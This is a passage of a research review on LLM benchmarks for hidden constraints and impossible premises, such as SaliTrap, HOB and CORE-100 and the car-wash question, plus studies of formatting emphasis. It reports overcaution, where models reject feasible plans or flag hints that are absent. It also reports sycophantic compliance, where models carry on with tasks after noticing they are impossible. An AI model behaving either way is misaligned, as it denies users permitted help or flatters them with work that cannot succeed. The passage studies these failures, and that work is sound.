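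### Whether the models lack the knowledge

Wu and colleagues argue that the models know the relevant facts but that the framing of the task suppresses this knowledge. To test this, they took the Sycophantic Compliance cases of four models and asked again in three ways. The first added a hint that the premise might be impossible. The second said outright that the question was a trap and asked the model to explain it. The third dropped the task and asked only whether a one-sentence statement of the underlying fact was true. The table shows how many of these cases became a Strict Pass:

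| Way of asking again | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 60.1% | 89.6% | 98.8% | 92.9% |
| Trap revealed | 95.5% | 90.4% | 98.9% | 92.8% |
| Fact alone | 94.1% | 91.3% | 96.5% | 90.1% |

These numbers are high, but the test covers only cases in which the model had already identified the trap and so had shown that it had the knowledge. It leaves out the Hard Fail cases, in which the model may have lacked that knowledge. For Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1, these were far more common than sycophantic compliance. The third question is also rather easy, because the statement already describes the impossibility and the model only has to confirm it.

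A second experiment gives better evidence, because it used all 1,145 items. Wu and colleagues put one of three short warnings before each item. The first told the model to check whether the tools, materials and conditions made the task possible, and to stop if they didn't. The second required a one-sentence verdict on feasibility before anything else. The third said that the question might contain a hidden impossible premise. In the table, "other" is whatever remains after trap avoidance and hard fails, which should be mostly Sycophantic Compliance:

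| Prompt | GLM-5.1: avoided | Hard fail | Other | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: avoided | Hard fail | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 25.9% | 27.1% | 47.0% | 13.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Check the conditions | 57.4% | 0.4% | 42.2% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Give a verdict first | 43.8% | 0.2% | 56.0% | 32.1% | 1.2% | 66.7% |
| Possible hidden premise | 47.8% | 5.1% | 47.1% | 34.7% | 12.2% | 53.1% |

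Hard fails nearly disappeared under the first two warnings, although neither named the specific problem, which supports the claim that the models usually had the knowledge. However, the "other" share fell only slightly in one case and stayed level or rose in the rest. The warnings apparently made models notice the impossibility much more often, but did much less to stop them from doing the task once they had noticed. This is surprising, since the first two warnings explicitly tell the model to stop. Wu and colleagues suspect that the required verdict sometimes became a formality that did not affect the rest of the answer.

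Experiments on the car-wash question itself also suggest that models have the knowledge but don't reliably use it. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question twenty times under each of six prompts. With no added instructions, the model never chose driving. Its success rate rose to 30% when the prompt added facts, including where the car was parked. The rate rose to 85% when the prompt made the model describe the situation and state the task before answering, so stating the goal helped more than extra facts.

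The improvement may not carry over to realistic use. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up study, reports that the framework reached 100% in a ten-line prompt but only 0% to 30% in a 60-line prompt like one a company might use in a product. Apparently, a model can overlook an instruction to consider the goal much as it overlooks the goal itself.

### Items that fooled a model, and no feasible controls

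Wu and colleagues acknowledge that SaliTrap's scores do not estimate how often models make such mistakes in everyday use. They built the benchmark by giving each draft item to one of four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7). If the model failed and the item sounded natural, the item became a candidate. If the model passed, another model rewrote the item to hide the trap better. Wu and colleagues then retested each candidate five times and kept it only if it usually produced the same type of failure. A model that makes one such mistake in a thousand ordinary conversations could still do badly on items chosen this way.

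All four solvers are among the twelve tested models, so the selection probably lowers their scores relative to the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 also rewrote and judged items during construction, and it seems to have judged the final responses too. The selection can't explain all of the low scores, because the eight models that took no part in it also did badly, and none of them scored above 44.5%.

A bigger problem is that every item is impossible, and Wu and colleagues describe no feasible control questions. A control for the funnel item might replace the funnel with a bucket and keep all the numbers, so that the right response would be to calculate the number of trips. Without such controls, a model that found fault with every plan could score well as long as its objections to the impossible ones were right. The warnings may also have made the models reject good plans, which can't be checked without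 controls. Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a benchmark of paired questions, to address this objection.

### Whether more numbers make the trap stronger

Wu and colleagues also report that trap avoidance falls, and late noticing rises, as the count of numbers in an item goes up. They offer a simple model of how this could happen. Each item has some evidence $\mu$ in favor of recognizing the trap, and each of its $m$ numbers subtracts a load $\lambda_j$ from it:

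$$P(\text{avoid}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mu - \lambda_1 - \dots - \lambda_m)}}$$

If a language model has an even chance of avoiding the trap without any numbers, six numbers with a load of 0.2 each would reduce that chance to 23%. This calculation assumes that no number ever helps, so the prediction that more numbers cannot raise avoidance follows from the assumption and isn't separate evidence for the trend.

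The data compare different items, not versions of the same item with more or fewer numbers. The trend appears within each of the four kinds of premise, so it isn't just because the hardest kind has the most numbers. But an item with ten numbers is probably also longer and more complicated than one with three, and either difference could make the impossibility harder to notice.

In a cleaner comparison, *BanglaMATH* (2025) added one to four pieces of irrelevant information to the same arithmetic problems. Adding two lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%. *QMFOL* tested whether length explained the drop in accuracy of Qwen3-32B, its least robust model, and found that extra text alone had almost no effect. Adding distractors can therefore cause errors, at least in arithmetic and formal logic.

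The same experiment would be easy to run for impossible premises. When Wu and colleagues built SaliTrap, they had a model check that each item would still contain a clear contradiction without its numbers and procedural details. They don't report scores for items with the numbers removed, and those scores would show how much of the failure the numbers cause.

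## The view that only paired questions can show what a cue does

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues argue that a correct answer to a single trap question doesn't show whether the model noticed the trap or just favors the cautious option. For example, a model may recommend driving to the car wash because it realizes the car has to be there, or because it treats driving as the safer answer whenever someone asks whether to walk or drive. To find out which, a tester has to ask a second question in which the hidden constraint no longer applies, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that considered whether the car was needed will now recommend walking, while a model that treats driving as safer will still recommend driving.

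The argument applies to clues as well as distractors. A model that flags every commission would pass even the mid-paragraph version of the consultant's contract. The test's author could detect this by adding a version in which the consultant earns 8% interest on overdue invoices instead of 8% of any follow-on contract. The consultant then gains nothing by recommending a second phase, so a model that still warns of a conflict of interest is probably reacting to the percentage.

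### How to score a pair

Li and colleagues call the version with the constraint Active and the version without it Removed. Both versions offer the same two actions. One is the constraint-heavy action, which is right if the constraint applies (driving), and the other is the shortcut that the cue suggests (walking). Let $p_A$ be the probability that a model chooses the constraint-heavy action in the Active version, and $p_R$ the probability that it chooses the same action in the Removed version. Selectivity is the difference between them:

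$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A model that always gets both versions right has a selectivity of 1. A model that always drives has a selectivity of 0, and so does one that always walks. To put selectivity on the same scale as accuracy, Li and colleagues average the model's accuracy on the two versions:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{p_A + (1 - p_R)}{2} = \frac{1 + S}{2}$$

An ordinary trap benchmark contains only Active questions, so its accuracy is $p_A$. How far this overstates balanced accuracy depends on two kinds of error. Over-activation is choosing the constraint-heavy action when the constraint is absent, which happens at a rate of $p_R$. Under-activation is missing the constraint when it applies, at a rate of $1 - p_A$. Subtracting balanced accuracy from $p_A$ gives

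$$p_A - \frac{1 + S}{2} = \frac{p_R - (1 - p_A)}{2}$$

Ordinary accuracy is therefore too high by half the difference between the two error rates. On CORE-100, the benchmark that Li and colleagues built from such pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 had a $p_A$ of 1.00 and a $p_R$ of 0.18. Its selectivity is 0.82 and its balanced accuracy is 0.91, so its perfect score on a test with only Active questions would have been 0.09 too high. Ordinary accuracy can also be too low. A model with a $p_A$ of 0.70 and a $p_R$ of 0.10 has a balanced accuracy of 0.80, which is 0.10 above its ordinary accuracy.

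These formulas treat the two errors as equally bad, which is debatable. Someone who walks to the car wash can't get the car washed, but someone who drives there for a gift card still gets it. Li and colleagues excluded scenarios in which both actions were acceptable, but an unnecessary drive is usually the smaller mistake. Selectivity measures how well a model's answers track the constraint, not how much harm its advice would do.

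### Varying the distance to the car wash

Li and colleagues first studied the car-wash question in seven models whose weights are public, which let them read off the exact probability of each answer. They scored each prompt by

$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

A score of 0 means the two answers are equally likely, and a score of 2 means walking is about seven times as likely as driving. They varied the distance in fourteen steps from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

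If the constraint decided the answer, the car-wash score would stay below zero and hardly change with distance. Instead, it fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee-shop score. The correlation between the two curves was between 0.80 and 0.97, and the constraint mainly moved the car-wash curve down:

| Model | Score at 10 m: coffee shop | Score at 10 m: car wash | First distance that favors driving: coffee shop | First distance that favors driving: car wash |
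|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.8 | 11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.1 | 2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | Never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Six of the seven models favored walking to a car wash 100 meters away in all six phrasings of the question. GPT-OSS-120B favored driving in all six, but the constraint lowered its score by only 2.5 on average, about as much as it lowered Qwen3.5-27B's (2.4) and far less than it lowered Qwen3-4B's (10.1). Both of those models answered wrongly. GPT-OSS-120B got the question right because it barely favored walking even to a coffee shop 10 meters away, so its right answer is little evidence of how well it uses the constraint.

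The results were similar for trips to fill the tank at a gas station and to replace a flat tire. In two further experiments, Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service, and how far someone would have to carry a heavy purchase. The cue again changed the score, but the constraint usually outweighed it. Five of six models made the right choice at every price, and four did at every distance.

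Li and colleagues call the downward shift "roughly constant", which fits some models better than others. In Qwen3-8B, the gap between the curves was 8.8 at 10 meters but only 4.9 on average. A high correlation doesn't show that the gap is constant, since two curves can correlate perfectly when one is twice as steep as the other. A slope may also be reasonable, because a longer distance gives a second reason to drive. Li and colleagues read the probabilities immediately after the question, so the curves describe the answers a model gives before it writes any reasoning.

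Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, examined the internal states of two of the same models. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal state whether it was reading an Active or a Removed question. The probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. It might only have detected the words that differ between the versions, so they also ran a causal test. They took a model's internal state after it had read a prompt that stated the constraint, and copied that state into the same model as it read the Active prompt. In Qwen3-14B this strengthened the preference for the right answer by 6.4 on the log scale, while the same copying barely affected Removed questions. In GPT-OSS-20B it changed almost nothing. Information about the constraint can evidently be present in a model without much affecting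 the answer, although the test changed only one layer and might have missed an effect elsewhere.

### HOB and the strength of the cue

The second study used HOB, the Heuristic Override Benchmark, to find out how common such failures are. HOB has 500 prompts, of which 142 are basic questions with a hidden constraint. The cue in each one is that an option is near, quick or cheap, or has a name that sounds right for the job. Li and colleagues sort the constraints into five kinds and report the average accuracy of fourteen models on each:

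| Kind of constraint | What the cue hides | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedural | The store is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | A gas station doesn't repair tires | 83.9% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tire can't be driven | 93.3% |

Overall accuracy was 84.2%. The car-wash question is therefore an unusually hard example, and models handle most other kinds of hidden constraint fairly well.

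Nineteen scenarios each came in three versions, with a strong, medium or weak cue. In the car-wash scenario, the car wash is "literally 50 meters from my front door" in the strong version, about ten minutes away on foot in the medium version, and about two miles away in the weak version. Average accuracy was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium cue and 84.3% with the weak cue, and accuracy rose at each step for twelve of the fourteen models.

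These results show that the cue affects the answer, but not that a weaker cue helps a model detect the constraint. Few people would walk two miles to a coffee shop, so even a model that ignored the car would be more likely to recommend driving there. The distance sweeps suggest that this effect of distance explains much of the gain. Testing a Removed version at each distance would have shown whether it does.

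HOB contains 141 rewritten questions without the constraint, and average accuracy on them was only 73.9%. This suggests over-activation but doesn't establish it, because the rewrites changed too many other things. The car-wash rewrite, for example, replaces a road trip with a friend's birthday. Li and colleagues audited 100 of these pairs, and only four met the standard they later set for a minimal pair, which is two versions of a test item that differ by one small edit. They also used a judge model that can mark down correct answers to the rewritten questions.

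### CORE-100

CORE-100 has 100 scenarios with much closer pairs. In one, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the constraint, because a person can carry a lamp. The Active and Removed versions differ in length by a quarter of a word on average and never by more than two words.

Li and colleagues began with 141 candidate scenarios. Five people rated each version and could answer that both actions were fine, that neither was, or that it depended. No rater saw two versions of the same scenario in the same round. A scenario qualified only if at least four of the five agreed on the right action in each version and two auditors confirmed that only the intended fact had changed. Some candidates failed because the constraint was less certain than it had seemed. One, for example, assumed that jewelry stores don't replace watch batteries. HOB's car-wash scenario seems to be among the failures, judging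 from its identification number.

Ten models answered each question seven times in July 2026 by choosing between two labeled options. A program read off the choice, so the scores don't depend on a judge model. The models appear here in order of selectivity:

| Model | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | Rank by $p_A$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 0.938 | 2 (tied) |
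| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 0.921 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 0.913 | 2 (tied) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 0.897 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 0.857 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.653 | 0.826 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 0.819 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 0.805 | 7 |
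| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.705 | 10 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | 0.933 | |

All ten models over-activated more often than they under-activated, so ordinary accuracy overstated every model's performance by 0.04 to 0.11. When the Removed questions were counted, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first place to fourth and DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second. The order of the top five is uncertain because, with 100 scenarios, their margins of error overlap, but they clearly outscored GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout.

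The errors are systematic. A model that guessed would sometimes get a pair backwards, choosing the shortcut in the Active version and the constraint-heavy action in the Removed one. Based on each model's most frequent answers, this happened in only one of the thousand combinations of model and scenario. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the constraint-heavy action in both versions of 19 scenarios and never chose the shortcut in both. A model that had memorized the answer to the famous car-wash question would produce the same pattern, so contamination could explain a little of the over-activation.

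Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, and only slightly. The human figure is also somewhat too high because Li and colleagues kept the scenarios on which these same raters agreed, so a fair comparison would need new raters.

Presence constraints were again the exception, with the models choosing correctly in 73% of Active questions, compared with 92% to nearly 100% for the other four kinds. GPT-5.4 was correct on 47% of these questions and Llama 4 Scout on 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes. Over-activation was about equally common for every kind of constraint. The models' caution is therefore general, but failures like the original car-wash answer mostly occur when an object has to be brought along.

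### What the irrelevant clause tested

CORE-100 has two more versions of each scenario, both based on the Active one. The Explicit version adds a clause that states the constraint, for example that the couch is far too heavy to carry. This clause might help simply because it adds text about the couch. The SalienceControl version therefore adds an irrelevant clause of similar length and syntax in the same position, for example that the couch has a light gray fabric cover. Any difference between the two must come from what the clause says.

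The irrelevant clause had almost no effect, changing accuracy by between −0.023 and +0.001 compared with the plain Active version. Stating the constraint helped the models that had often missed it, while the strongest models had little room to improve. Compared with the irrelevant clause, the Explicit clause raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 0.16, GPT-OSS-120B's by 0.12 and Qwen3-32B's by 0.11.

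SalienceControl is a weak test of salience. The added clause is ordinary prose that follows the rest of the description, without emphatic wording, bold type or a paragraph of its own. In many prompts, an editing slip makes the clause look slightly odd by starting it with a lowercase letter after a full stop, but this did no visible harm. The prompts are also only a few sentences long, so a model can hardly overlook anything in them. The result shows that adding one plain detail to a short question does little damage, but it doesn't show what happens when a detail stands alone in a ten-page file, as the consultant's commission might.

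An earlier experiment had a less reassuring result. In May 2026, Li, Krishnan and Padman tested fourteen models on an earlier version of the scenarios, with neutral filler sentences that only loosely matched the surrounding text. Accuracy fell for all fourteen, from 0.82 to 0.72 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.79 to 0.63 for Llama 4 Scout. The filler may have distracted the models because it seemed out of place, but the grading and the scenarios also differed from those in the later experiment, so the cause is uncertain.

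### Strong content and strong form

In this debate, "cue" can refer to an item's content or to its form, and salience concerns only form. A distance of 50 meters is a strong cue because it is a good reason to walk on most errands, and it would be equally good in small print in the middle of a paragraph. Capitals make a line a strong cue whatever it says.

The distance sweeps and HOB's three levels of cue strength mostly vary content. They show that models give too much weight to a consideration that is usually relevant, which is a problem of judgment, not layout. HOB occasionally mixes the two, as with the word "literally" in the strong version of the car-wash scenario, so its figures can't separate them. The work of Li and colleagues therefore provides little evidence for or against the claim that a conspicuous layout distracts models from the task.

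But their method would suit that question well. A tester could take the CORE-100 pairs and put the distance or price on a separate line in both versions, leaving the words unchanged. If the layout draws models toward the shortcut, $p_A$ and $p_R$ should both fall. If it helps them consider the whole situation, selectivity should rise. With only Active questions, a tester would see the second effect as an improvement but could not distinguish it from a general shift toward the constraint-heavy action.

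### The dispute over prompting fixes

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* reports that short warnings raised trap avoidance on SaliTrap by 18 to 31 percentage points in two models. Li and colleagues found almost no benefit from similar instructions on CORE-100. They tried three: to think step by step, to list the conditions that must be true for the goal to be accomplished, and to break the goal down into the steps or resources it requires. A fourth, the counterfactual check, told the model to imagine that the most salient resource or place was unavailable. Li and colleagues kept it out of the main comparison because it comes close to giving away what the test measures. The table shows the change in selectivity:

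| Model | Step by step | List conditions | Break down goal | Counterfactual check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 | −0.070 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 | +0.009 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 | +0.026 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 | −0.311 |

The first three columns show the twelve comparisons Li and colleagues planned in advance. With twelve tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is nearly an even chance of at least one false positive, so they corrected for the number of tests. Only one result remained significant, the gain of 0.041 for DeepSeek R1 when it broke down the goal. Two others would have been significant without the correction, and both were losses. The experiment could still have missed modest gains, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 includes an improvement of up to 0.10 from listing conditions.

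The counterfactual check is the clearest example of why the Removed questions matter. It barely changed DeepSeek R1's accuracy on Active questions, so it would have looked harmless on an ordinary trap benchmark. But on Removed questions, the model chose the constraint-heavy action 31 percentage points more often with the check.

The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. SaliTrap has no feasible control questions, so trap avoidance corresponds to $p_A$, nothing corresponds to $p_R$, and a general rise in caution would look like a success. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) shows how large such an effect can be. Models told to report any hints in a question reported every real one, but also reported hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none. If the two experiments are comparable, selectivity was only about 0.32.

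Caution probably does not explain all of SaliTrap's gains, though. The change in selectivity is the rise in $p_A$ minus the rise in $p_R$, so GLM-5.1's gain of 31 points would disappear only if the same warning made it reject feasible plans 31 points more often. The counterfactual check raised $p_R$ by that much in DeepSeek R1, but none of the three ordinary instructions raised it by more than five points in any model.

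The benchmarks also left different amounts of room for improvement. Without a warning, the two models in the SaliTrap experiment avoided 26% and 13% of the traps. The four models on CORE-100 already answered 87% to 100% of the Active questions correctly, so a prompt that only reminded them of the constraint could add little. But GPT-OSS-120B had room to improve and still did worse on Active questions when it listed conditions or broke down the goal, so this isn't the whole explanation. The wording may also matter, since SaliTrap's most effective warning told the model to stop if the premise failed, whereas the CORE-100 instructions asked only for a list or a plan before the answer.

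Li and colleagues had found a large gain with HOB. When GPT-5.4 listed conditions first, the share of all 500 prompts that it answered correctly ten times out of ten rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. Llama 4 Scout's share rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but the improvement came from questions without a constraint. Its score on questions with a constraint, which the instruction was meant to help with, fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of question, so greater caution can't explain its gain. Li and colleagues don't know why the gain disappeared on CORE-100, since the pairs, the answer format and the grading all changed at once.

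Grading may explain some of the disagreement. In the May experiment, Li, Krishnan and Padman found that the same four instructions reduced accuracy on Removed questions by 28 to 65 points in all ten models tested. For Claude Opus 4.6, thinking step by step lowered accuracy by 40 points in May but only about one point in July. A judge model graded the May answers, and it may have penalized answers that mentioned the constraint even when they reached the right conclusion.

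Other researchers have started to include controls. *Beyond Blind Compliance* (2026), a benchmark for tasks that combine images with text, pairs tasks that contain a trap with tasks that don't, and counts how often a model wrongly refuses the tasks without a trap. A wrong answer to one of these tasks doesn't count as a refusal, so the measure separates excessive caution from ordinary mistakes.

### Two studies of a single question

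Two studies of prompt structure, from February and March 2026, also report large gains, but only on the car-wash question and without a Removed version. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better when Jo had it use the STAR framework (situation, task, action, result). By the standard of Li and colleagues, the gain could just be a shift toward answering "drive".

Jo's transcripts offer some evidence against that. In all 17 successful answers, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash. In the three failures, it had described the task in terms of the person. The answer thus depended on whether the model had included the car in its statement of the goal, which a general preference for driving wouldn't predict. The STAR framework also made mistakes harder to undo, though the sample is very small. When Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the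 model corrected itself in 95% of the cases where it had been given no instructions, but in only two of the three STAR failures.

In the March study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, the framework mostly failed once Jo put it into the long prompt of an interview-coaching product. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In one trial the model began with "Short answer: Walk", then worked out that the car had to be there and recommended driving.

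But that trial came from a separate manual test. In the version of the long prompt that scored 0%, none of the twenty answers mentioned the constraint, so answering too early can't be the whole problem. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and to keep most answers under 60 words. Jo also used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and didn't test it without a prompt, so the framework may not fully explain the short prompt's perfect score. Asking the gift-card question under each prompt would have shown whether the framework made the model account for the car or just made it more likely to recommend driving.

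## The view that emphasis is part of what a document says

Writers mark what matters in their documents, and good readers use the marks. On this view, a benchmark author who strips out all emphasis removes information along with the unwanted hints, and tests models on documents unlike the ones people write.

Some formatting is part of what a document says. If someone has struck out a price of $40 and typed $45 beside it, a version without the strikethrough shows two prices and no sign of which is current. *ParseBench* (2026), a benchmark for software that converts documents into text for AI models, therefore scores strikethrough as part of the content. Its successor, *ParseBench-2* (2026), counts losing it as a critical error. Capitals can also carry meaning. In internet standards, "MUST" is a defined term for a strict requirement, and *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key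 Words* (Leiba, 2017) clarified that such words have their defined meaning only in capitals.

Emphasis can also have legal weight. When a bankrupt person agrees to keep paying a debt, US law has required the agreement to include a "clear and conspicuous" statement of the right to cancel. The Ninth Circuit's *In Re Darlene M. Bassett* (2002) borrowed a definition from commercial law, which counts a term as conspicuous if it is in larger type or in a contrasting type or color. Retyping a long contract in uniform type could therefore affect whether it is enforceable.

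Red type on an important rule only shows that the author considers that rule more important than the rules around it. It doesn't change what the rule requires, so the case for keeping the red type depends on how useful it is to know the author's priorities.

### What models lose with the formatting

The best evidence for this view is in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026). Companies usually run a Word file through a converter before a model reads it, and many converters keep the words but lose the formatting. Zhao and colleagues scanned 6,462 policy documents and found deliberate red text or highlighting in 32.8% of them. In 10.3%, the emphasis fell on a sentence that stated an obligation.

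They then built a test from 84 documents containing 332 requirements in red or highlighted text and 4,192 unmarked ones. The model had to list every requirement the author had singled out. A program checked the list by matching the opening words of each requirement, so the scores don't depend on a judge model.

The score is F1, the measure used in BAIT. It combines precision $P$, the share of listed requirements that the author had marked, with recall $R$, the share of marked requirements that the model listed:

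$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

For example, if the author marked 16 requirements and the model lists 10, of which 8 are right, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.62.

Claude Opus 4.6 answered the same question about the same documents after different converters had processed them. The table leaves out some variants, and the recall figures follow from the precision and F1 that Zhao and colleagues report:

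| Converter | Precision | Recall | F1 | Unmarked requirements wrongly listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' own | 0.824 | 0.59 | 0.690 | 1.1% |
| docx2python, which keeps formatting | 0.797 | 0.46 | 0.586 | 1.0% |
| docling, which loses color and highlighting | 0.196 | 0.12 | 0.150 | 4.3% |
| Plain text | 0.437 | 0.04 | 0.075 | 0.5% |

With docling, the model wrongly listed about four times as many unmarked requirements as with full formatting. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model guesses when it can't see the marks. That fits the docling result but not the plain text result, which had the fewest false positives because the model listed hardly anything.

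The difference may come from formatting that docling keeps. Zhao and colleagues also ran the converters on questions about Word files from Microsoft's *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026). On questions about fonts, docling scored 0.312 and plain text 0.083, so docling evidently keeps some font information. The model may have mistaken a leftover cue, such as bold, for the mark it was looking for. If so, removing only some of the emphasis can mislead a model more than removing all of it.

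Microsoft wrote the Office questions, so they also provide an outside check. On the 38 that depended on formatting, plain text scored 0.184, docx2python 0.750 and Zhao and colleagues' converter 0.816. Plain text was sometimes factually wrong too. In a separate check of 28 edits that Word had recorded, it lost the value entirely in 16 cases and kept only the outdated value in three.

Five other models tried to find the marked requirements, and all scored below 0.08 on plain text. But keeping the formatting didn't guarantee a good score. With Zhao and colleagues' converter, Claude Opus 5 scored only 0.358 and Claude Sonnet 5 only 0.164, although both are newer than Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the requirements Sonnet 5 listed were correct, but it found just 9% of the marked ones. All the models could make such a list, since each scored at least 0.87 on a control document that named the important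 requirements in ordinary words. Some apparently didn't treat red type or highlighting as a sign that the author had singled something out.

Explaining the marks helped some models. Zhao and colleagues' converter showed where the red text was and also labeled the paragraph a critical warning. In an experiment whose design they fixed in advance, these labels raised Opus 4.6's average score per document by 0.085. The result barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the benefit was clear in three of the six models. By Maloo's standards, such a label would be an editorial hint, because the converter has interpreted the mark for the model.

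### Color, highlighting and rarity

Zhao and colleagues removed one kind of cue at a time, leaving the words unchanged, to find out which cues mattered. The average score per document fell by 0.302 without highlighting and by 0.262 without color. Removing bold, italics, strikethrough or the fixed-width type used for code changed it by no more than 0.003. Each loss occurred in the documents that used the removed cue. Without color, F1 fell from 0.699 to 0.214 on the documents that used color for emphasis, while the highlighted documents were hardly affected.

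Zhao and colleagues attribute this to rarity. One document contained over a thousand bold markers, and an author who puts every heading and defined term in bold hasn't singled anything out. Authors use red type and highlighting more sparingly, so these marks are more informative.

The logic is sound. Suppose that 5 of a document's 100 requirements are crucial. If the author highlights those 5 plus 5 others, a highlighted requirement has a 50% chance of being crucial. If the author highlights all 100, the chance is 5%, the same as without any highlighting. The Ninth Circuit similarly observed that a sentence in capitals probably isn't conspicuous when it is deep in a long paragraph of capitals.

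But the experiment doesn't test this explanation, because the answer key counted only red text and highlighting. A requirement in bold was a wrong answer unless it was also red or highlighted, so bold could hardly raise the score, however rare it was. Bold could have lowered the score by drawing the model to the wrong requirements, but the results suggest this rarely happened while the color and highlighting were still there. Testing the explanation would require documents whose authors used bold sparingly and an answer key that counted it.

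A different experiment offers some support for the rarity explanation. *SelfElicit* (Liu, Amjad and colleagues, 2025) used a model's attention weights to find the sentences most relevant to a question, then marked them and told the model that the markers indicated important evidence. On HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining facts from different passages, this raised the exact-match score of Llama-3.1-8B from 58.9% to 68.5%. Marking the whole text as important raised it only to 60.7%. The larger Llama-3.1-70B rose from 71.8% to 75.9% with selective marks and fell to 71.3% when everything was marked. However, the selected sentences were relevant as well as few, and separating the two effects would have required marking equally few irrelevant sentences.

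Color may have a further advantage when a model receives pages as images instead of converted text. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) reports that most models identified the color of text in images at least 97% of the time, but the best score for identifying its style, such as bold or italic, was 33.6%. Models usually mistook bold and italic text for regular type.

### Whether the wording gives the marks away

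If authors marked only the requirements that already sounded urgent, a model could find them without any formatting. Zhao and colleagues tested this using AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen marked requirement above a randomly chosen unmarked one. Guessing gives 0.5. A rule based on urgent words scored 0.508, and one based on sentence length scored 0.492. A simple classifier, trained on the wording of marked and unmarked requirements in other documents, scored 0.664.

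The wording therefore contained a little information about the marks. The result for urgent words is partly due to the test's design, because Zhao and colleagues had excluded documents in which only the marked requirements contained such words. They also call 0.664 a ceiling for any method that ignores formatting. That claim is too strong, because the classifier used only short sequences of words and letters, and a reader who understood the policies might do better.

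There is a parallel in speech. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tried to predict from a transcript how strongly a speaker had stressed each word. Their best text model chose the correct class out of three 68.8% of the time. They argue that the words determine only part of the emphasis and that a listener has to hear the rest.

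A mark that readers can't predict from the wording doesn't necessarily indicate importance, though. An author might highlight a rule because it is new, or because a colleague still has to check it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the same visual device means different things in different departments, yet in their answer key they treat every red or highlighted requirement as singled out for attention. They checked the labels against page images, which can show that a line is red but not why. Human annotators have not yet validated the labels.

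### Finding the marks and reasoning about the document

A bigger limitation is that the task asks about the emphasis itself. A document without marks doesn't show which requirements the author marked. The drop from 0.690 to 0.075 shows that models can use emphasis when asked about it, but not that emphasis helps them reason about anything else.

Suppose, for example, that the company's lawyer had highlighted the 8% commission in the consultant's contract. A model that received the contract as plain text could not say which term was highlighted, but it could still warn the finance director about the conflict of interest, because the words contain everything it needs for that. Highlighting might make the warning more likely, but asking a model what was highlighted can't show whether it does.

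The *SelfElicit* experiment comes closer, since its questions are about the content of the text. On average, selective marks raised scores by 5.0% to 11.7% in six open models, though not on every dataset. *Look Twice* (Morini, Sarto and colleagues, 2026) reports average gains of 3.1 to 12.5 percentage points in ten models that read both text and images. Its method also deletes material it judges irrelevant, so the marks may not account for all of the gains.

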